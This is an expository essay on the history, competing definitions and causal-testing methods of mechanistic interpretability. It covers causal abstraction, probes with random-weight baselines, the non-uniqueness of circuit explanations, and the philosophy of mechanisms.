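| July 2024 | ICML workshop | Reverse engineering algorithms, often by finding circuits | Narrow technical, with a looser call for papers |
| August 2024 | First NEMI workshop | All aspects of interpretability | Broad cultural |
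| 2025 | BlackboxNLP | Reverse engineering, as one topic beside saliency and probing | Narrow technical |
| August 2025 | Second NEMI workshop | How models compute internally, including probes and feature attribution | Broad technical |
| December 2025 | NeurIPS workshop | Using internal states to understand networks | Broad technical |
| July 2026 | ICML workshop | How neural networks function | Broad cultural |

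The calls for papers probably make the change in meaning look bigger than it was. Organisers want a full programme, so they have good reason not to turn people away, whereas someone giving a tutorial has to explain how the subject differs from related fields. The 2024 announcement described some welcome submissions as untraditional, so its author must have had a narrower tradition in mind. Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out a more technical reason for the drift. Nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting its parts, so inspection alone easily came to count as mechanistic interpretability.

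The proposal for ICML 2026 suggests that the field's goal had become controversial. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, the ambitious approach seeks a complete mechanistic understanding of a model, while the pragmatic one seeks interventions that improve safety and measures progress on substitute tasks. Reverse engineering defined the field in 2021, but by 2026 people could argue against pursuing it in full and still belong to the field.

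### How many papers use the phrase?

Attendance grew quickly. More than 600 people came to the NeurIPS workshop in 2025, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno. Publication counts are harder to interpret.

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They found isolated works between 2010 and 2022, and 23 publications in 2024. For comparison, the number of works on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024.

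The figure of 23 is certainly too low to reflect the amount of research, since a single workshop accepted 93 papers that year. Its organisers did not publish formal proceedings, so the database would have missed most of them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka were aware of the problem. Much of the work appeared on blogs and forums, and some researchers did relevant studies without knowing the name. Searches for the phrase alone also returned papers from biology, physics and engineering, so some of the early hits may have nothing to do with Olah's term.

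In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, at three of the five AI conferences they studied. They excluded unrelated disciplines by using only papers from the conferences' main programmes, a total of 80,814 between 2017 and 2025. A language model ranked candidate keywords from each paper's title, and from the authors' keywords where available, by how closely they matched the whole paper. The researchers then merged different spellings of the same topic.

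That is about one in 200 of the 19,800 papers accepted that year, while "large language models" was a topic of roughly 1,296. The method misses workshops and papers that use the phrase only in the main text. Both studies count uses of a label, so they can't separate growth in the research from wider use of the name. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote in November 2025 that academia had not broadly adopted the term. That may have been fair for database publications, but attendance at NeurIPS the following month makes it look dated.

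### The phrase in public

The best-known public statement on the subject is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He described mechanistic interpretability as the field that grew out of Olah's attempt to open the black box systematically, and dated its early era to 2014–2020, mostly before the phrase appeared in print. His history largely follows the narrow cultural sense of the term, since it runs from Google through OpenAI to Anthropic and leaves out the NLP interpretability community. He acknowledged that it reflected what he had seen himself.

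In the rest of the essay, Amodei mostly wrote "interpretability" without the adjective and replaced the compiled-program comparison with a medical one. He wanted an "MRI for AI" that could reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power. He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A probe that reliably detected lying would meet Amodei's goal even if nobody could explain the computation behind the lie, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain works. His practical aims therefore assume the broad technical sense of the term.

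Amodei thought it was too early for governments to require companies to perform such scans, because it wasn't clear what a law should specify. He proposed instead that companies be required to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Under such a rule, the breadth of the term would matter in practice, because a company that ran a few probes could report that it used interpretability.

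Universities have given the public even looser definitions. Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) introduced the subject with questions about why AI systems can settle mathematical conjectures but also agree with users who intend harm. It defined mechanistic interpretability as the subfield that tries to answer such questions and use the answers to improve AI. This broad cultural sense suited the event, where nearly 300 people heard talks on the geometry of representations, where AI systems "look" in complex images, and how to automatically monitor language models' thinking.

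The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (November 2026) stayed closer to the broad technical sense, describing the subject as looking inside AI models to understand how they process information. It announced the survey by Fazl Barez and colleagues, who wrote that previously scattered research communities had increasingly converged under the term. They also counted much earlier work as part of the field's history, including Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study of how the internal state of a small recurrent network changes as it reads a sentence word by word. The survey will contribute to a handbook on mechanistic interpretability for AI safety and provide the basis for "Interpretability for AI Safety", a course Barez will teach at Oxford in early 2027.

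## Must research be causal to count as mechanistic?

In 2025, BlackboxNLP listed probing and mechanistic interpretability as separate topics, while NEMI listed probing as part of mechanistic interpretability. The disagreement is largely about causality. Probing doesn't show that a model uses the information a probe finds, so people who expect mechanistic research to explain causes exclude it. Four technical definitions of the term are in use, and they differ mostly in how much causal explanation they require.

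### From a complete causal path to any look inside

The strictest definition requires a complete causal path from a model's input, through its internal representations, to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace this definition to work on causal abstraction (explained below) and to *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024). The survey defines a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to an effect. Under this definition, mechanistic interpretability should recover a network's algorithm, which Mueller and colleagues roughly equate with a complete causal graph that explains how the model will generalise. They recommend this definition but acknowledge that researchers who use the term "mechanistic interpretability" often require less.

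In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research only needs to find causal mechanisms that explain part of how a model gets from input to output. Philosophers have several accounts of what a mechanism is, but Saphra and Wiegreffe use a simple one from the study of causality. They define a causal mechanism as a function that turns some of a system's variables, the causes, into others, the effects, in a law-like way. In a transformer, the causes might be the activations that an attention head reads, and the effect might be what it writes. A study that only compares prompts with answers doesn't qualify, because it doesn't examine anything between the input and the output. A study that only records which inputs make a neuron fire doesn't qualify either.

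Sharkey and colleagues use a third definition, under which mechanistic interpretability investigates "the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization". Generalisation is a network's ability to handle inputs that were not in its training data. They contrast this work with two older kinds of interpretability research, one that builds models simple enough to understand from the start and one that explains single decisions, as saliency maps do. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies how a model solves a whole class of problems. Although the word "mechanisms" sounds causal, their examples include probes and sparse autoencoders, provided these find representations that carry information across many inputs. They evidently included probes on purpose, since they warn in the same review that probes detect correlations and not causal variables.

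The broad technical sense is the loosest of the four and accepts any description of a model's internals.

Each definition is generally more permissive than the one before, but there are exceptions. For example, patching one attention head on the string "ABABA" gives causal evidence about a single prediction. This fits the narrow technical sense, but it wouldn't explain how the model handles a class of problems until someone repeated the experiment on many strings.

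### How to test a hypothesis about an algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction gives the strict definitions most of their precision. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) begins by observing that researchers who have a network's weights already know all the low-level causal facts about it. They lack a simpler account that people can follow, and a way to check that it is true of the network rather than a "just-so" story.

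In this theory, a causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism that calculates each variable from the others. A network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, and a short algorithm is also a causal model. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each of its variables corresponds to a separate group of activations, and changing those activations has the same effect as changing the variable. Researchers can ignore activations that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, combine several activations into one variable, and combine many numerical values into a single value such as "true".

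Suppose a network receives three numbers, a, b and c, and returns their sum. A researcher suspects that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that added b and c first would return the same totals. The researcher picks a group of neurons that might hold S and runs the network on two inputs. The base input is (1, 2, 3), so S is 3 and the output is 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), so S is 9.

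In an interchange intervention, the network processes the base input again, but the chosen neurons take the values they had on the source input. If those neurons hold S, the network should add 9 to the base input's 3 and return 12. If they hold nothing relevant, the output should stay at 6.

An output of 12 is encouraging but leaves a good deal open. Each number in the source input is three larger than its counterpart in the base input, so neurons that held b + c would also produce 12. A source input of (2, 4, 7) is more informative:

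| What the neurons hold | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

The operation is the same as activation patching. Geiger and colleagues propose using the two names as synonyms, although researchers have also used "patching" for other interventions. The theory adds a definite prediction of the new output.

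Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts / all swaps tested

If the adding network gave the predicted total in 90 of 100 swaps, its score would be 90%. When the base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so the score equals ordinary accuracy. Researchers also have to compare the score with chance, which is 50% for a task with two equally common answers.

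Geiger and colleagues work through such a task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to follow this algorithm. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs for swapping the result of one check, and 531,441 for swapping both results from different sources. The network passed all of these tests.

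A trained network is harder to analyze because its weights have no obvious meaning and its variables may be spread over several neurons, as in the earlier example of neurons that hold "car + cat" and "car − cat". Distributed alignment search, a method from the same group, learns a rotation of the activations that separates these variables. The experimenter swaps values in the rotated activations, then rotates them back. With a suitable rotation, the obvious algorithm also fitted a network trained on the shapes task.

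Causal abstraction covers much more than circuits. Giving a model an input is an intervention, so Geiger and colleagues can describe a behavioural test as a causal model with only two variables, the input and the output. Behavioural tests are therefore causal, but they fall outside mechanistic interpretability because they leave out everything between the input and the output.

### Six kinds of study

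A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into features, which researchers name by looking at the inputs that activate them. The logit lens applies a transformer's final step, the matrix that scores every possible next token, to activations from partway through the model. These scores suggest what the model would predict if it stopped there.

"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies indirect objects. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". According to the study, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from that name, and a final group copies the remaining name.

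| Study | Complete causal path | Causal mechanism for part of the path | Mechanisms of generalisation | Any study of internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | No | No | No | No |
| Probe | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder without interventions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logit lens | No | Disputed | Probably | Yes |
| Induction heads | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect-object circuit | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

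The logit lens has a better claim to be causal than an ordinary probe because it uses the model's own final matrix, which converts the running list of numbers into the output. Anything an early layer adds to that list therefore affects the output unless later layers cancel it. But later layers often change the list a great deal, and they may also use information that the final matrix can't decode. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that critics consider the method's causal explanation largely incomplete.

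They also judge that induction heads fail the strictest test. A complete account of "ABABA" would explain how the model recognises the string as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting another "B". Their judgement seems right for full-size models but is more debatable for the two-layer models in which Elhage and colleagues found the heads, because those models contain little else and the team had expressed the path from input tokens to output scores as a sum of separate terms.

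The indirect-object circuit comes closest to meeting the strictest definition, since it traces the names from the prompt to the prediction. It still seems to fall just short because the account mainly explains attention heads and covers only sentences of one particular form.

Induction heads also raise the question of whether the evidence must be causal, or only the claim. For Mueller and colleagues, a causal method generally means one that intervenes on the model or its inputs. Elhage and colleagues drew much of their evidence from the weights, without changing anything. Their conclusion was still causal, because the weights determine how one component affects the next. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the narrow technical sense as requiring a causal claim, so careful work on weights qualifies. Requiring interventions would exclude some of the work for which Olah coined the phrase.

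### What a strict definition gains and costs

The usual argument for requiring causal evidence is that non-causal results are often of little use for predicting how a model will behave. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. It might have recognised that the request was toxic, or it might have reacted to the mention of a particular demographic group. A probe could find both pieces of information in the activations, but the model's behaviour on the next request depends on which one caused the refusal. Sharkey and colleagues cite a similar mistake by image classifiers, which identified a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it.

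Probes can also seem to succeed when there is nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis appeared to show activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for those that succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights.

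One of its experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers trained probes to distinguish positive from negative film reviews, using BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights they had set at random. To find out whether the real model stood out, they calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (1 + number of random copies)

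A small p-value means that copies of the model with random weights rarely do as well as the real one. Every layer of the real BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. In probes for parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

A network with random weights still gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. Much of the information the probes found was already in the words, and the random layers preserved it. Probes can still be useful, but guessing is the wrong baseline for judging them. In the same paper's test of a small language model's knowledge of geography, the trained model's later layers encoded the latitude and longitude of places clearly better than random layers did.

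There are also arguments against the strictest definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that it excludes most early work in mechanistic interpretability and that few researchers have adopted it. It also leaves out the field's best-known discovery, the induction head, so it needs an unusually good justification. Even Mueller and colleagues use the term more broadly when they discuss history. They say the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, was arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study because it inspected each weight and activation of small networks to see what rules they had learned.

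Complete explanations may also be of little use to people. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people usually explain an event by its immediate causes, and an account of everything that contributed to a model's output would be a burden. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. The complete causal path in a large model would have far more, and any version short enough to read would have to omit some of them.

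A third objection is that causal tests come after other stages of the same research. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. A sparse autoencoder belongs mainly to the first stage. It seems odd to say that a researcher who finds features in January and intervenes on them in March only began doing mechanistic work in March. This is a good reason to call a project mechanistic before it has produced a causal result, but a weaker reason to call the features themselves a mechanism before anyone has tested them.

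### Causal explanations of networks that learned nothing

The case for strictness assumes that causal tests weed out false explanations. Since 2025, several studies have cast doubt on this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined how researchers match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. Distributed alignment search does this with a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible transformation, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the transformation is unrestricted, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to essentially any algorithm that also solves it.

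Two of the proof's assumptions about the network are especially important. Each layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, and for every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations must produce it. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated transformation can then identify the inputs involved, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. A researcher could therefore "confirm" that the adding network computes a + b first even if it really starts with b + c, because the transformation would be performing the computation that the researcher attributed to the network.

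The theorem only shows that such a transformation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one from examples. They used the indirect-object task and Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". With a non-linear transformation, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task even with full training. The largest model learned the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex transformation gave near-perfect scores from the start of training.

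Results on the shapes task were similar. On an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50%, the most powerful transformation scored over 80%.

Linear transformations did better as a test. In the largest Pythia model, their scores roughly followed the model's own ability and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but admitted they couldn't turn the intuition into a formal argument. They compared the problem to an older debate about probes, which NLP researchers never settled. In that debate, a more powerful classifier finds more information but gives less assurance that the model uses it.

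A linear restriction is not obviously correct either. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. By November 2026, *Parasite Features* (2026) could cite growing evidence that models' representations are more complex than the linear hypothesis allows. It also showed that some linear transformations can mislead researchers by linking features that have no causal connection in the model, so that the combination imitates the variable they were looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. This happened with a linear transformation more flexible than a rotation, so a strict limit reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

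A simple check exposed the false explanations of the indirect-object task. When Sutter and colleagues tested the learned transformation on sentences with names that were not in its training data, accuracy was low. An algorithm for finding the indirect object should work for any name, so this is good evidence that the transformation had not found one. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead. Sharkey and colleagues' emphasis on generalisation is helpful here, even though their definition is looser about causality. An explanation meant to cover a whole class of problems should hold for members of the class that nobody used to find it.

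### Several explanations that fit equally well

Other studies have asked whether causal tests single out one explanation even when the network has learned its task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are different ways to build XOR from simpler operations:

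- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

One way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Another is to check separately for each of the two cases where exactly one input is 1. Two networks that use these different methods work differently, although their answers always agree.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These sub-networks had 45,543 interpretations in total, or about 536 each on average, in which the neurons' activations were consistent with a set of logical operations. The researchers then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that might carry out the steps. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm's steps to neurons that had an interchange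 intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits went from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't reliably single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubted that anyone should reject a quite different explanation for having one extra neuron. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after about four functions.

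*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains the problem with an even smaller example. A system copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal variables, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the system's behaviour and may report A as the circuit, while one who switches off A may report B. Both experiments are valid causal tests, and the two circuits are the same size.

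A different intervention resolves this. Suppose X is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1. The real system outputs 1, but someone who believes that only B matters would wrongly predict 0. Forcing B to 1 also refutes the theory that only A matters, which leaves only the circuit that contains both. Interchange interventions include this kind of test, so they distinguish between theories better than removing components does. But here the researcher knew where the two pathways were. In a large network, spare pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that separate them is an unsolved problem.

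As Méloux and colleagues noted, tiny networks may be a poor guide to language models. Studies published in 2026 suggest that larger models have the same problem in some form, but they disagree about how serious it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found circuits that had different parts but could replace one another, so the differences may be harmless.

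*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is less reassuring. It varied seven choices an analyst has to make, each within reasonable limits, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The two papers varied different things, so both could be right. The second result is more worrying for anyone who has to rely on a published circuit, since readers seldom know what circuit other reasonable choices would have produced. The paper focused particularly on explanations that a company might submit to a regulator.

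How much a circuit explains also depends on the size of its components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Circuits made of large components, such as attention heads and whole blocks, were consistent for a given task, but circuits for unrelated tasks shared most of their blocks, so they are too coarse to explain how a model does a particular task. Circuits made of single neurons differed from task to task but were not consistent within one, so they may describe the chosen examples more than the task.

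The ambiguity may depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons that seemed responsible for answers to natural-language questions. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

These results weaken the case for defining the field by causality. A causal requirement would exclude useful preliminary work and still admit explanations of networks that had learned nothing. It is still reasonable to require causal evidence from anyone who claims to have found a mechanism, but such a claim also needs a comparison with random weights, a test on new kinds of input and some account of alternative explanations. None of the four definitions includes all of these requirements.

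It is less clear whether an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They also recall a dispute over distributed alignment search, in which critics argued that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model works. Defenders replied, in part, that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and control the model.

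That answer may satisfy someone who wants to steer a model in familiar situations. It is less satisfactory for safety, where people want to know what a model will do in untested situations, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on the next one. It also fits badly with the idea of reverse engineering a compiled program, which suggests there is a single program to recover, whereas more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons met the field's own criteria.

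## Does "mechanism" mean here what it means in the philosophy of science?

In the narrow technical sense of mechanistic interpretability, any law-like function from causes to effects counts as a mechanism. Philosophers of science have developed a richer account since the 1990s, mostly from examples in biology and neuroscience, and some now apply it to neural networks. Circuits fit this account fairly well, although they don't depend on particular physical parts as biological mechanisms do.

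Olah probably didn't take the word from these philosophers. When he recalled coining the phrase, he mentioned saliency maps, weights and algorithms. Others made the connection later, including Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, whose history of the field starts with the study of mechanisms in science and philosophy.

### Parts, activities and organisation

In the seventeenth century, a mechanical explanation had to reduce every change to pieces of matter moving and pushing one another. Today's "new mechanists" allow many more kinds of cause, such as chemical attraction. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do) organised so that they regularly produce a certain result from certain starting conditions.

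One of their examples is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. An arriving electrical signal repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped section of the protein, which turns and opens a pore. Other sections bend into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions then flow in and make the inside of the cell positive. The organisation matters as much as the parts, because the corkscrew-shaped section could not open the pore from somewhere else.

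Machamer and colleagues thought it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only through its parts, inputs, outputs and changes of state. A formula could accurately give the flow of sodium at every voltage and still leave out how a corkscrew-shaped part of the channel rotates to open it. By this standard, a function from causes to effects is not enough to describe a mechanism.

A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between start and finish, but it doesn't have to go down to the smallest particles. Researchers in each field stop at parts they consider unproblematic, and neurobiologists rarely go below molecules and chemical bonds. Scientists also use abstract outlines, or schemata, such as the rule that cells copy DNA into RNA and use the RNA to make protein.

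The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a looser definition that many philosophers now share and that also covers mechanisms that work only once. The standard diagram, from a 2007 book by Craver, shows a whole system's behaviour above the parts that produce it, and each part may have its own mechanism. The entry also lists things that are not mechanisms, including correlations, spatial arrangements, classifications and mathematical truths. Several of these resemble published interpretability results.

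### Two attention heads as a mechanism

One can describe the induction circuit in the same terms as the sodium channel:

| | Sodium channel | Induction circuit on "ABABA" |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | The inside of the cell becomes positive | The model predicts "B" |
| Starting conditions | More sodium outside than inside; an arriving signal | Trained weights; the five letters |
| Entities | Corkscrew, pore, sodium ions | Previous-token head, induction head, the list of numbers at each position |
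| Activities | Repelling, turning, opening, flowing | Attending, matching, copying, adding |
| Organisation | The corkscrew's movement opens the pore | The previous-token head comes first and leaves its marks where the induction head looks for them |

If the two heads swapped layers, the circuit would fail because the induction head would run before the marks it depends on existed. The account has few gaps for the smallest models but is much less complete for full-size ones.

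The account of the circuit also leaves out why the heads formed during training, but that is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes constitutive explanations, which describe how something works inside, from etiological ones, which describe its causal history. An account of the circuit can succeed as a constitutive explanation without explaining how the circuit formed.

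The activities are harder to match. Machamer and colleagues identify an activity partly by its rate, its duration and the energy it needs. "Attending" and "copying" are names for arithmetic with learned numbers, and the explanation depends only on the order of the steps. It would be the same whether the arithmetic took a microsecond or a day. The heads don't have a fixed physical location either, since an engineer can move the model to different chips and the description of the circuit will still be true.

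### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can study a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level covers which steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers how physical hardware carries out the steps.

At the computational level, a model given "ABABA" predicts whatever followed "A" before, a sensible rule because texts repeat themselves. At the algorithmic level, it marks each position with the preceding token and looks for a mark that matches the current token. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another route in GPT-2, which would be a different algorithm for the same computation.

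*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) places the weights and matrix multiplications at the implementation level, together with the hardware, and notes that researchers already know almost everything about this level. They lack an explanation at the higher levels that is detailed enough to turn into a working program. Mechanistic interpretability is therefore mainly an attempt to get from implementation to algorithm, which is also how Olah described his team's goal. The term is a little unfortunate, because Marr and Poggio used "mechanisms" for whatever carries out an algorithm, which is the part of a network that researchers already know best.

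The new mechanists use "level" for the relation between a whole and its parts. An attention head is part of the induction circuit, and the comparison of a query with a key is part of the head. One can ask all of Marr's questions about each of the three. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no level is more mechanistic than the others.

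### Does a mechanism need physical parts?

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) applies the new mechanists' account to explainable AI (XAI), the wider effort to make AI decisions understandable. He considers the objection that neural networks are not genuine mechanisms. A strict mechanist might require an explanation to describe the actual structures that produce the behavior being explained. But a network is normally a mathematical specification that a computer simulates with operations on large tables of numbers. Unless it runs on special hardware with one physical unit for each neuron, no component of the machine can be identified as a particular neuron.

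Rabiza replies that an account of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out some structural details. These details rarely matter for explaining a decision, but they can, for example when a self-driving car's processor is too slow to recognise images in time. He also relies on the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who argued that the parts of a computing system can have functions whatever they are made of. Even a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes letters on a tape, has parts whose organised activities explain what it computes. Rabiza assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware, and acknowledges that this deserves more discussion.

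*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes an argument about theories of consciousness that critics could also use here. If two physically different systems perform the same computation, the computation can't be identical to either system. It must be an abstract type, and adding details about the mechanism only makes the type narrower. The same reasoning would apply to the induction circuit, which could run on many kinds of chip.

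A circuit diagram isn't itself a mechanism, but it can still be a good description of one. Barez and colleagues explicitly distinguish the mechanism, which is the organisation of activations and transformations that produces a behaviour, from the circuit, which is a way to describe it. The usual diagram of protein synthesis is also abstract, and biologists use it to explain what happens in real cells. Machamer and colleagues wrote that an algorithm that models protein synthesis becomes an actual mechanism, though one "of a very different kind", once it runs on a machine. By the same reasoning, a running language model contains mechanisms, while a file of weights on a disk only determines which mechanisms there will be when someone runs it.

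More troublingly, networks may often lack suitable parts of any kind. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, considers a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double each number and then add two, or add one and then double. Given a 3, the first method produces 6 as an intermediate value and the second produces 4, but both output 8. On the usual view, the network follows one of these algorithms only if some part of it holds that algorithm's intermediate value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly say that an explanation should match a network's activations at every layer, not only its output. Morrison objects that researchers have found parts that hold intermediate values in only a handful of cases, perhaps because networks rarely have them.

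Morrison suggests identifying a network's algorithm by what the network learns quickly. A network that computes 2x + 2 needs one change to compute 4x + 2, but two to compute 4x + 4. A network that computes 2(x + 1) needs two changes to compute 4x + 2, but only one to compute 4x + 4. Morrison trained two small networks on the original task and then retrained them on new ones. One learned tasks like 4x + 4 faster, and the other learned tasks like 4x + 2 faster, so by his test they used different algorithms. Two toy networks are weak evidence, and the result depends on the training method. If Morrison is right, however, a network could follow an algorithm without having identifiable parts that carry out its steps. It would then have no mechanism for that algorithm in the new mechanists' sense.

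### Studying networks like organisms

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) focus more on how researchers discover mechanisms than on what mechanisms are made of. They criticise explainable AI for a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which developers make separate tools for different users and questions. LIME, for example, approximates a classifier with a simpler model to show which features mattered for a particular decision. Such tools can be useful, but they don't explain how the system works as a whole or what it will do with unfamiliar inputs.

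Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label that read "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map might highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the word instead of the fruit. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that responded to both images and text, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

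Kästner and Crook recommend the strategies that biologists use on organisms. Researchers decompose a behaviour into simpler functions, localise each function in some part of the system, and recompose the system to check that the parts produce the behaviour. Olah's team took all three steps in its work on curve detectors. It sorted neurons into families by what they detect, traced their connections back to the input, and rebuilt the circuit by hand. The team also ruled out the rival explanation that the neurons responded to particular curved objects rather than to curves in general. It tested them with artificial curves and found that their responses did not depend on colour or fill.

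Kästner and Crook use "mechanistic interpretability" for this coordinated strategy, not for any one technique. They compare individual techniques to EEG, which measures electrical activity in the brain but can't reveal the brain's structure. So a saliency map could contribute to mechanistic research, while a single patching experiment would hardly count as mechanistic research on its own. Their usage is close to Olah's original one, because *Zoom In* also compared neural networks to organisms. It is also compatible with the later comparison to compiled programs, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decomposition and localisation as methods of reverse engineering.

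Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the word misleads people because it suggests clockwork that scientists can understand step by step, whereas complex systems are often hard to understand that way. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule. Williams and colleagues answer that mechanists have no preference for the smallest parts, and Kästner and Crook add that researchers need not explain all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 one by one, because patterns recur and abstract descriptions are often enough. These are good defences of the word, but they don't establish that large models have higher-level parts simple enough to understand.

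Biologists' methods have not yet explained the brain either. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful about AI because researchers know every weight and can carry out any experiment with perfect precision. But Méloux and colleagues had the same advantages with their tiny XOR networks and still found tens of thousands of explanations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that researchers in neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability face similar bottlenecks when they infer mechanisms from observations. They propose five principles for making these inferences more rigorous.

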